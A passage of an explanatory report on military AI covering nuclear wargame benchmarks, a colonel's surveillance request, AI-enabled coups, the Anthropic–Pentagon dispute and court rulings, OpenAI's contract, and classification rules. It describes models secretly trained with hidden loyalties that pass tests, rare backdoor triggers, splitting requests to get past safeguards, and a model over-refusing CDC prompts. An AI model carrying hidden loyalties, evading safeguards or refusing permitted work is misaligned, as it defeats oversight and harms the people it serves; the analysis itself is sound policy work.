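The largest recent test had much more reassuring results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the AI company Scale AI, uses 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models answered every version of each question five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

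Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of these answers. Nuclear threats appeared in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Both this test and Payne's included GPT-5.2, so newer or safer models alone cannot explain the gap between their results.

Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had an independent 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, it would do so in about 28% of games (1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28). The rest probably comes from the design. Payne's models faced an opponent who escalated in return, and every game ended with a winner. The instructions also gave the leaders personalities. Gemini's boast about its reputation for unpredictability is less worrying because the instructions described the leader it was playing as unpredictable.

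When a model is used as an adviser, the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found may matter more than the averages. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A colonel who asks only once can't tell that another run might have given a very different answer.

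She could ask the same question five times. This would take little effort and would reveal the worst instability, but agreement among the answers would not show that the advice was good. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

The models' advice also varied by country. They chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the difference may be appropriate. Adding sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most about eight percentage points.

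### Comparing models with human players

None of this shows that models are more warlike than people, because most of the experiments had no human players. As Payne says, the rate of nuclear use in his games was remarkably high by historical standards, but players of a game, whether models or people, don't have a real leader's fear of dying in a nuclear war.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues write more cautiously that they can be. Both add that the models' choices changed with the details of the scenario. The study tested older models and included no nuclear options, so it is only modest evidence of how current systems would behave in a nuclear crisis.

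*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) uses a fairer format, giving six models and a group of MBA students identical briefings and menus of actions in four simulations. Any difference between their choices therefore can't be due to different briefings or options. However, because the comparison group was business students rather than military commanders, matching their choices does not meet any standard that should matter to a command.

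### From a game to a command post

A prompted game is a poor guide to how often a real command system would recommend escalation. Jensen and colleagues state that their single multiple-choice questions do not approximate real use. The answer choices left out consulting allies, sending private signals and asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers.

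Like other experiments on public models, the games are useful mainly as a guide to what to test in the military variant. If a public model becomes far more aggressive near a deadline, someone should test the military variant with and without a deadline. If a public model gives contradictory answers to the same question, someone should ask the military variant one question many times. These tests take little effort, so a programme has no good excuse for not running them.

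They would still leave out the human. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the more likely danger is that a model influences the person who decides. The West Point experiment measured that influence when the right answer was visible in the picture, in details such as a wing or tail. An officer in a crisis has no such details to check the model's advice against.

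A better experiment would give the same crisis to two groups of officers, one with the system's advice and one without, and record how often the advice changed their decisions. It would need the military version of the model, its real instructions and officers who make such decisions in their work.

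## Misuse by authorised users, and what developers can limit or see

Major Lind's command bombed the food warehouse by mistake. A model can also cause harm by giving an authorised user exactly what they asked for.

### Surveillance by someone with permission

Colonel Dray, also fictional, commands the base where Captain Hale works. Protesters have stood at his gates for a month, and he suspects that some of his staff are talking to them. His security office has bought phone location records from a data broker to study traffic around the base. Dray asks a model on his classified network to work out who the protesters are, where they live and which of them have met his staff.

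An analyst might need three hours to trace one phone to a name, an address and a list of contacts. For 5,000 protesters, that is 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of work for one person. Dray would need a team, and somebody on it would probably ask whether the work was legal. A model could do the matching overnight without anyone else knowing he had asked for it.

Dray has opened only files he is authorised to open, so a monitoring programme that looks for people exceeding their permissions may not flag him. If someone above him gave the order, the staff who read the logs would also work for that person.

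The law offers less protection against misuse than it should. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, in which case an honest analyst could spy on people by accident.

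### AI-enabled coups

The model lets Dray act without the people who might have refused. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies the same idea to seizing a whole state. Davidson, a senior research fellow at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, also discusses it in a long podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to run ministries and technicians to keep the phones working. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn somebody. If machines can do their jobs, a would-be dictator has far fewer people to persuade.

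A head of state could openly order that military AI obey him personally, whatever the law or the chain of command requires.

A hidden loyalty is harder to spot. Someone at the developer could train a model to serve one person while it appears to work normally for everyone else. If that model later helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and an army could then unknowingly install a compromised version.

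A few executives or officials could also keep the best models to themselves. With a system far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy, they could act before their rivals knew it existed.

Secrecy matters because plots often fail when somebody talks. If each of *n* people who know about a plot has an independent chance *q* of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To use invented numbers, if *q* is 5%, a plot known to 100 people stays secret about 0.6% of the time, and one known to five people about 77% of the time. AI reduces *n* by replacing recruits. Classification reduces *n* further by limiting who may look at the system, and it probably reduces *q* too, because a witness who tells the wrong person risks prosecution. Real conspirators influence one another, so their chances of reporting aren't independent, but reducing either *n* or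 *q* still helps the plotter.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and they want auditors to search for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person directs enough of it to take power. The Pentagon now uses several suppliers, though for other reasons.

The argument is a forecast about later systems, since neither a chatbot on SIPRNet nor Hale's fuel planner can arrest a legislator. The danger depends on armed forces handing much more of their physical power to machines, and generals have good reasons to do that slowly. But the paper's point about past coups is fair. Some succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed out of it, so a plotter may not need to control most of the machines.

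There are also technical reasons to doubt that a hidden loyalty would work. It would have to survive further training, stay hidden through every test and then work in a situation its makers could only guess at. No case has been publicly confirmed in a deployed model, but this offers little reassurance because a few hundred test tasks could easily miss a rare trigger. Still, making a model carry out a coup would be much harder than making it change a single figure on cue, such as doubling a pump's capacity.

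The objection that seems hardest to answer is to the remedy of training models to refuse unlawful orders. Such a model has to judge which orders are unlawful, often with partial information and sometimes during a war, and it will sometimes refuse lawful ones. Its developer also shapes how it judges, which gives a private company influence over an army. An executive who can have a model trained to refuse certain orders can also have it trained to be loyal to a particular person or group. Outside auditors could check for such refusals and loyalties, but on a classified network they would need the government's permission.

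### Five ways to restrain Colonel Dray

A developer that wants to stop Dray has several tools, and they depend on different people.

| Means | Does it work on an isolated network? | Who can switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Only if users obey it | The developer can waive it, and users can ignore it |
| Contract clause | It still binds the Pentagon, but the developer may never learn of a breach | Both sides by amendment, or the Pentagon by changing supplier |
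| Safeguards trained into the model | Yes | The developer before delivery, and afterwards anyone able to retrain or replace the model |
| Developer staff with clearances | Yes, if the Pentagon admits them | The Pentagon by withdrawing access, or the developer by withdrawing its staff |
| Logs | Yes, if someone reads them | Whoever runs the network |

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users, in March 2025. Its usage policy was looser than the public one. By January 2026 the policy allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

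Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found that this policy was purely contractual because Anthropic could neither watch nor control the deployed model. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. If Dray had typed his request into Claude Gov, it might have received a very high score without anyone at Anthropic knowing.

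Safeguards trained into a model don't depend on anyone monitoring its use, but they can interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A determined user can often get around such safeguards by splitting up the task. Dray could ask for phones near the gate on Monday, addresses on Tuesday and his staff's contacts on Wednesday, and each request would look like ordinary base security.

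Cleared staff could connect the three requests, since they can ask what the colonel is doing. But a handful of engineers can't read everything a large command types, and they work there only as long as the Pentagon lets them.

### What Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

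Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, based his argument largely on reliability. Between December and March, he told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, by email that Claude's training and testing had not made it safe for either use. The company thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. Amodei said he was not questioning how the military ran its operations, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict the company's founding values.

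A better model would weaken the argument about weapons but would not settle the one about surveillance, because a model that tracks Americans more accurately may be a greater threat to them.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had already ordered in a memo of 9 January that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" provision. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic still refused by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

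Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business.

### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". His institute says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal.

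Officials also thought Anthropic's rules were unnecessary because compliance with American law should be enough, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Decoder. OpenAI, which negotiated with the same department, said the Pentagon regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans to use OpenAI's models for it. Anthropic could reasonably ask why the Pentagon would not then put the ban in writing. Officials probably did not want to argue over each supplier's list of exceptions during an operation.

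Another worry was dependability. In a CNBC interview in November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He said weapons developers make up much of the military's supply chain, so a tool they cannot use is a risk to that supply chain. The restrictions he described are broader than the two in the court record. He may have been thinking of Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms, which could bind a contractor that builds missiles.

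The Pentagon's lawyers also argued that because nobody can fully inspect a large model, the customer has to rely on the supplier's good faith, and that Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" had destroyed that trust. This is a concern about hidden loyalties in which Anthropic is the suspect.

Together these are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which everyone agreed it was free to do, but much weaker reasons to stop a missile manufacturer from using Claude for payroll. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the fear of sabotage applied equally to the AI companies it kept as suppliers.

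The Pentagon's behaviour didn't fit the accusation very well either. It had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it kept negotiating after the designation, telling the company "we are very close here". The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a *Washington Post* report that the military was still using Claude to support its bombing of Iran. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's complaint that it had to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while other contractors could not use it. In the Pentagon's defence, removing software during a war is also dangerous, and a commander might accept a risk for six months that she would not accept for much longer.

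### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth made two designations under different procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Roger Parloff, who covered the California case for the legal publication Lawfare, noted that both sides agreed to let the judge decide from the written record.

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", and her order expressly left it free to change suppliers (Lin, 2026). Michael called the decision "a disgrace" with "dozens of factual errors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

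On 8 April, however, the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, left the other designation in force and attributed it to Anthropic's refusal. The judges gave more weight to the military's wartime needs than to one company's financial harm (order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had broken the procurement statute. The government's original theory was that Anthropic kept a back door into deployed models. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported that she found no such access existed. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation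 Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she added that the company could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if anyone had asked. Anthropic won four of its five claims and lost the one about the separation of powers.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, upholding the second designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it doing work the contract allowed. The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but held that the question under this statute was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

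The rulings conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. Lin decided that the government had punished a critic. The Washington judges had "no quarrel" with her conclusions but were applying a law that, as they read it, requires no bad motive. Anthropic's lack of a back door does not fully answer Katsas's point, because a supplier could still change the next version before delivering it.

In the Washington ruling, the majority pointed out that Anthropic, by its own admission, "encodes restrictions into Claude". If such restrictions can justify excluding a supplier, developers have a strong reason to leave them out of military models, even though trained-in restrictions are the only safeguard on the list that works on an isolated network with nobody watching.

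Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the majority had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to cover practically every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*), and warned that companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

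The full court had not decided by 20 November whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to do so because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample for a forecast.

The Pentagon had meanwhile removed Claude. A spokesperson announced a complete halt in October, but Michael was more guarded in November. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not use Claude for war or supply-chain activities, or for the things Anthropic refused to allow. He did not rule out other uses.

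### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI published parts of its agreement for classified use on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, and added new language on 2 March. OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It also says the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. The agreement's wording matters because OpenAI accepted the phrase that Anthropic had refused.

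**General use.** The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. Everything that follows is an exception to this permission.

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon says the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". This limit applies only where another rule already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by rewriting its policy. The published text gives a date for Directive 3000.09 in a sentence about testing, but none for the policies that require human control, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI's reading.

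OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on board, whereas its models run only in the cloud. Cloud-only access is a real obstacle for a drone that has lost contact with its base, but less of one for a weapon with a working data link, which could in principle receive instructions from a model in a data centre.

**High-stakes decisions.** The system is not allowed to take over decisions that require a human's approval "under the same authorities". This limit also depends on other rules, so it doesn't cover decisions that no rule reserves for a human.

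The original text on surveillance banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing law. Critics asked what constrained monitoring would look like. The March addition is much better because it prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans and covers personal data bought from companies. Colonel Dray's request would clearly violate it.

But the new clause covers only intentional surveillance. If Dray asked for a security assessment of everyone who regularly comes near the base, and the results included the protesters, his lawyer could argue that nobody had intended to monitor them.

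**Intelligence agencies.** OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement, but this assurance is not in the two passages of new contract language that OpenAI quotes. The Intercept (2026) reported widespread criticism of the original terms and complained that a week of muddled messaging had raised more doubts about what OpenAI would do for the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the additions were meant to make the company's principles "very clear".

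**Law enforcement.** The Pentagon may use the system for domestic law enforcement only where the law permits it. The relevant laws include the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police. This restriction, too, mostly commits the Pentagon to following existing law.

OpenAI says it runs its own filters, provides cleared staff and refuses to supply models without safety training. If the Pentagon broke the terms, the company could end the contract. OpenAI describes the deal as giving it control over the filters, but the contract language it quotes does not mention that control, so outsiders cannot tell how firmly the Pentagon is bound to respect it.

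Anthropic insisted on plainer prohibitions but had no way to check compliance. OpenAI accepted limits that mostly follow existing law, and says it can check whether they are followed. For surveillance, OpenAI's amended terms may well protect Americans better, provided its monitors work as described and it is willing to act on what they find, even after seeing how the Pentagon treated a supplier that refused. For autonomous weapons, Anthropic's terms were stronger because a change in Pentagon policy could not have affected them. Neither company has published evidence from classified use.

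### The Minab school strike

During the 2026 war, a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International called it an unlawful American strike and said it killed 156 people, including 120 children. Human Rights Watch said investigators should examine it as a possible war crime.

In a Bloomberg interview in June, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike. Nobody has publicly established that it did. His answer does not imply that Claude was used, because a company that could not see prompts or risk scores would have to give the same answer about any target in Iran, including those where Claude had no part.

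To find out, somebody would need the target's file, which the government holds. It should show where the coordinates came from, whether any software proposed or ranked the site, and who approved it. Unnamed sources have blamed outdated coordinates, which could lead to such a strike with or without a model.

Amodei added that if Claude had been involved, the use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines. This follows from their wording, though it surprised some people. The company had refused mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human control. Suggesting targets to an officer is neither of these, even if the target is wrong and the officer has ten seconds to check it. OpenAI's published clauses would allow it too. The months of argument over contract terms concerned uses that the companies considered illegitimate, but the case of Major Lind's warehouse involved an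 ordinary, permitted use that went badly.

To prevent more mistakes of that kind, a developer would need the military to tell it about past ones. The clauses OpenAI has published do not require this. One of OpenAI's cleared engineers might still learn that a model had contributed to a strike, but could not tell the public.

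## Deciding what can be made public

An engineer with a security clearance who learns that a model contributed to a strike can't simply tell the public. But the officials in charge of the secret can publish part of it, and American rules allow them to disclose more than they usually do.

### What officials may classify

Most American secrecy comes from an executive order rather than an act of Congress. President Obama signed the current one, Executive Order 13526, in December 2009. It was still in use on 28 August 2026, when the Air Force asked companies for software to manage its requirements, according to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*.

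The order *Classified National Security Information* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2009) sets four conditions for classifying a fact. An official with the proper authority must make the decision. The government must own, produce or control the information. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, intelligence methods and the vulnerabilities of installations. The official must also reasonably expect a leak to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage.

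Almost any fact about Major Lind's targeting software fits one of the categories, so the last condition matters most. To withhold an error rate, the official should be able to explain what an enemy would do with it, because the fact that it concerns a weapons system is not a sufficient reason.

Officials who have significant doubt about whether to classify something are supposed to leave it unclassified, and if they are unsure of the level, they should choose the lower one. Classification normally expires within 10 years, and within 25 at most, with exceptions for information such as the identities of spies.

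The order also forbids officials to classify information to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error", to prevent embarrassment or to restrain competition. An air force therefore can't classify a report to hide that a colonel forgot to require a test, but it can classify the same report because it reveals where drones fly. An outsider who sees only the refusal to release it can't tell which reason was the real one. People who already hold the information are best placed to object. The order encourages them to challenge classifications they believe are improper, promises them protection from retribution, and lets them appeal to an interagency panel.

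The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governs information about nuclear weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* calls it the most notable exception to a classification system that presidents otherwise run by executive order. Under the Act, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it. In 1979 the government used this rule against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer said he had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article for several months, until others published similar material and the government dropped the case. In principle, a chatbot that inferred a warhead's design from harmless inputs could also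 produce Restricted Data that no official had seen.

People who receive access to the most sensitive secrets also sign agreements to submit their later writing for pre-publication review, often for the rest of their lives. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not argue that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let it take his earnings from the book. The protections for people who challenge a classification do not cover manuscripts under pre-publication review.

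AI researchers who get a security clearance can examine Lind's software, but may then need permission to publish an article about targeting errors, even one based on public experiments. Those without a clearance can publish freely but have much less to report.

### The mosaic effect

Reviewers also have to watch for the mosaic effect, in which individually harmless facts together reveal a secret. Suppose an enemy wants to know which of 125 airbases uses a new targeting system. One press release mentions a humid climate, another mentions a recent runway repair, and a contractor's job advertisement mentions a particular drone. If each detail fits one base in five, and the details are unrelated, the first leaves 25 candidates, the second leaves five and the third leaves one.

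In 2018, analysts noticed that Strava, an exercise app, had published a world map of its users' routes. Soldiers had recorded their runs, and although no single run was much of a secret, together the tracks outlined military sites in Syria and Afghanistan.

Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts, but only if the combination reveals a connection that meets the standards for classification and that the separate facts don't already reveal. Without this limit, an official could withhold every fact about military AI indefinitely, because almost any fact could help reveal a secret when combined with others. A reviewer who cites this risk, known as the mosaic effect, should have to tell at least one other cleared person what secret the combined facts would reveal.

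AI probably makes the problem worse. A foreign spy service could search thousands of press releases with the same kind of model that could match protesters' phones to their addresses for Colonel Dray.

### A procedure for sorting facts

Most documents contain some facts that can be made public and some that can't, but officials often ask whether a whole document can be released. The order already requires them to mark which portions are classified. When classified material is a small part of a document, the order tells them to move that material to a separate addendum whenever practicable, or to write a version that more people can read.

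A reviewer could start by breaking the report into single facts and ruling out secrecy for any that fail the order's tests. The reviewer could then sort the rest by type and, for each type, compare how much publication would help an adversary with how much secrecy would harm safety. The entries below are sensible starting points, but a particular case may justify a different decision.

| Type of fact | Help to an adversary | Loss to safety if withheld | Usual form |
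|---|---|---|---|
| A use exists | Usually small | Large, since outsiders cannot ask about it | Full publication, after a delay if an operation depends on surprise |
| Governing policy | Small | Large, since nobody can compare conduct with the rules | Full publication, with a classified annex for operational limits |
| Test method | Moderate, if it reveals what testers overlook | Moderate | Public outline, with the actual questions in an annex |
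| Aggregate failure rate | Usually small | Large | A range instead of a figure |
| General cause of a failure | Small, especially after a repair | Large, since other programmes may share it | Sanitised summary, as soon as possible |
| Weakness of a named system | Large until somebody fixes it | Large for its users and supplier, smaller for everyone else | Private report, then another review after the repair |

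A classified annex is the secret part of a report whose main text is public. A sanitised summary is a public version of a secret finding that leaves out the damaging details.

The government already publishes facts of the first two types. The Pentagon announced the eight companies supplying AI to classified networks. In June 2026, President Trump issued a memo on military and national security AI that required an updated directive on autonomous weapons and restricted the use of AI for unlawful surveillance, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). A soldier or legislator can use such a memo to ask whether a unit is following the rules, and it is of very little use to an enemy.

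Deciding whether to publish test methods is harder. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes another order that month, which directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. Keeping the questions secret is reasonable, because a developer who had them could train a model to pass. But publishing the details that outsiders need to judge a pass, such as the number of trials and who marked the answers, would reveal very little.

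An overall failure rate is less useful to an enemy than it sounds. If Lind's enemies learn that her software mislabels between 5% and 10% of sites, they still don't know which ones. But the failure rate for a particular condition, such as snow or a certain kind of netting, should be classed with the weaknesses.

The general cause of a failure is often the most valuable fact to publish. If 20 other programmes have the same gap in their testing, and each has a 10% chance of the same fault, a public warning would reach two faulty programmes on average, even if the people sending it are not cleared to know that those programmes exist.

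Reviewers should count only the additional help that publication would give an adversary. If a foreign laboratory can find a weakness by testing the public chatbot for an afternoon, keeping it secret mostly stops the people who could fix it from learning about it.

Close cases are difficult because publication is hard to reverse. Under the order, an agency may reclassify a properly released fact only if, among other conditions, it can reasonably recover the information without drawing attention to it. That is rarely possible once a page is on the internet. The order nevertheless favours release when there is significant doubt about the need to classify. A short delay with a fixed end date is usually better than an indefinite refusal, provided someone has to justify any extension.

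The final step is to combine the facts approved for release with what is already public and check whether together they reveal something that should stay secret (the mosaic effect). Ideally a second person does this, because the author already knows the secret and can easily miss what the text reveals.

### Precedents from aircraft, bombs and software

Militaries have faced similar disclosure problems before. After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally runs two investigations. A safety board tries to prevent future accidents and can promise witnesses confidentiality. An accident board gathers its own testimony and writes a public report. The safety board gives the accident board the factual evidence but withholds the confidential statements and its own analysis.

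In 1973 a pilot was badly injured when he ejected from an F-106, and he sued the companies responsible for the ejection equipment. The companies requested witnesses' confidential statements to use in the lawsuit. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that freedom of information law did not entitle the companies to the statements. The Air Force had argued that witnesses, including manufacturers, would be less frank if their words could end up in court.

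Military AI could use the same arrangement. Both boards would receive the logs and the model's version number, but only the safety board would hear testimony such as a tired officer's admission that she had approved 40 sites without looking at them. The main weakness is that no one may open an investigation in the first place, because a wrong coordinate in a database is easier to overlook than a crashed jet.

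The Pentagon has also published summaries of accidents with its most secret weapons. Its *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (1981) lists 32 between 1950 and 1980. One entry describes a B-52 that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two bombs. The entry covers the damage, the surviving crew and a missing piece of uranium, but omits how close one bomb came to detonating. In a 1969 memo that became public in 2013, an engineer at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

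Another entry covers a plane that rolled off an aircraft carrier in 1965 carrying a nuclear bomb. The summary put the loss "more than 500 miles from land", but in 1989 the public learned that the ship had been about 80 miles from a Japanese island. These summaries are good evidence that a military can acknowledge terrible accidents without publishing a bomb design. However, a sanitised summary can also mislead readers on the point they care about, and they may not find out for decades. Somebody outside the programme should therefore compare each summary with the classified original.

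The closest precedent for deciding whether to disclose a weakness in a named system comes from software. When an American agency discovers a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, it can tell the maker, who can then fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. Officials from several agencies choose between these options through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. They consider how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for intelligence. If they disclose it, they tell the maker privately before the public. If they keep it secret, they must reconsider later.

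The government has said that it disclosed 39 flaws through this process in fiscal year 2023, but not how many it kept secret. Keeping a flaw secret can lead to harm. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools that experts widely attribute to the National Security Agency. A month later, criminals used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

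A software company can often patch a flaw, but retraining an AI model to see through camouflage might take months and only partly work. If publication has to wait for a repair, it could never happen, so a reviewer should also set a latest date for reconsidering the decision to withhold. The June 2026 order created a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws, but that role would not obviously cover a model that puts a warehouse on the wrong street.

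### One incident in three texts

An invented incident shows how the sorting works. On 3 March, technicians fit a new camera to some of the drones that supply Lind's targeting software. The new camera's angle differs from the old one's by one degree, but the software still uses the old angle. At 6 kilometres, this error shifts the calculated position of a point on the ground by about 105 metres (6,000 × tan 1°). A week later, the software produces coordinates for 40 sites and misplaces three. An analyst notices that the coordinates for one fuel depot are in a lake, and nobody strikes any of the three sites.

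The new camera photographed only five of the 40 sites. Three of those pictures were the mistakes. The camera took the other two from 2 kilometres away, where the error was about 35 metres, within the unit's 50-metre limit.

The operating unit needs a classified warning that it can act on immediately.

> HARROW has given wrong positions for some sites since technicians fitted the K7 camera on 3 March. The K7 points one degree away from the old camera's angle, and HARROW does not correct for this. At 6 kilometres the error is about 105 metres. Corrected coordinates for sites 12, 19 and 33 follow. Do not approve any site from a K7 picture until technicians confirm the repair. Recheck every K7 site you have approved since 3 March.

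A cleared congressional committee needs to know how the fault got through and whether it could happen elsewhere. The same text would serve as a classified annex, whether or not a statute requires the report.

> In one command, the targeting software HARROW misplaced 3 of 40 sites after technicians fitted the K7 camera to some drones on 3 March. The new camera had photographed five of the 40 sites, including all three that HARROW misplaced. The errors were more than twice the unit's limit. An analyst found them a week after the change, and no strike used the wrong positions. The programme did not require a new test after a sensor change. Two other commands use HARROW with this camera and have not finished checking their sites. The supplier expects to deliver a repair by 1 April.

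The public version comes out once all three commands have installed the repair.

> Earlier this year, AI-assisted targeting software gave wrong positions for fewer than one in ten of a group of sites. All the errors followed a change of camera, and they affected more than half of the sites photographed by the new camera. The software was still using the old camera's settings, and the programme had not retested it. A staff member noticed the fault, and no strike used the wrong positions. The programme has repaired the software and now retests it after every sensor change. Congress has received a classified report.

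The deletions have different reasons.

| Detail | Who receives it | Reason for deleting it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Site numbers and coordinates | Unit | The committee can judge the fault without them, and each extra copy could leak targets |
| Names of the software and camera | Unit and committee | An enemy could match them to a contractor's brochure and then to an aircraft |
| Exact dates | Unit and committee | Someone watching the airfield could work out which drones have the new camera |
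| Number of commands affected | Committee | It would tell an enemy how widely the military uses the system |
| "3 of 40" | Committee | The 40 is the length of a target list, and the unit already has the list |
| One degree and 105 metres | Unit | Together they reveal how far the drones stay from their targets |
| Supplier's repair date | Committee | Until then, an enemy would know how long the fault will last |

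Deleting only the 6-kilometre figure from the unit's warning would not be enough, because the angle and the size of the error form a small mosaic. Either the 105-metre error or the one-degree angle alone would tell an enemy little about the drones, but an enemy who has both can divide 105 by tan 1° and get about 6 kilometres.

Replacing "3 of 40" with "7.5%" would not hide the number of sites well, because 40 is the smallest number that gives that percentage. "Fewer than one in ten" is safer and loses little precision, because even if the errors were random, 3 out of 40 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 20%, at 95% confidence.

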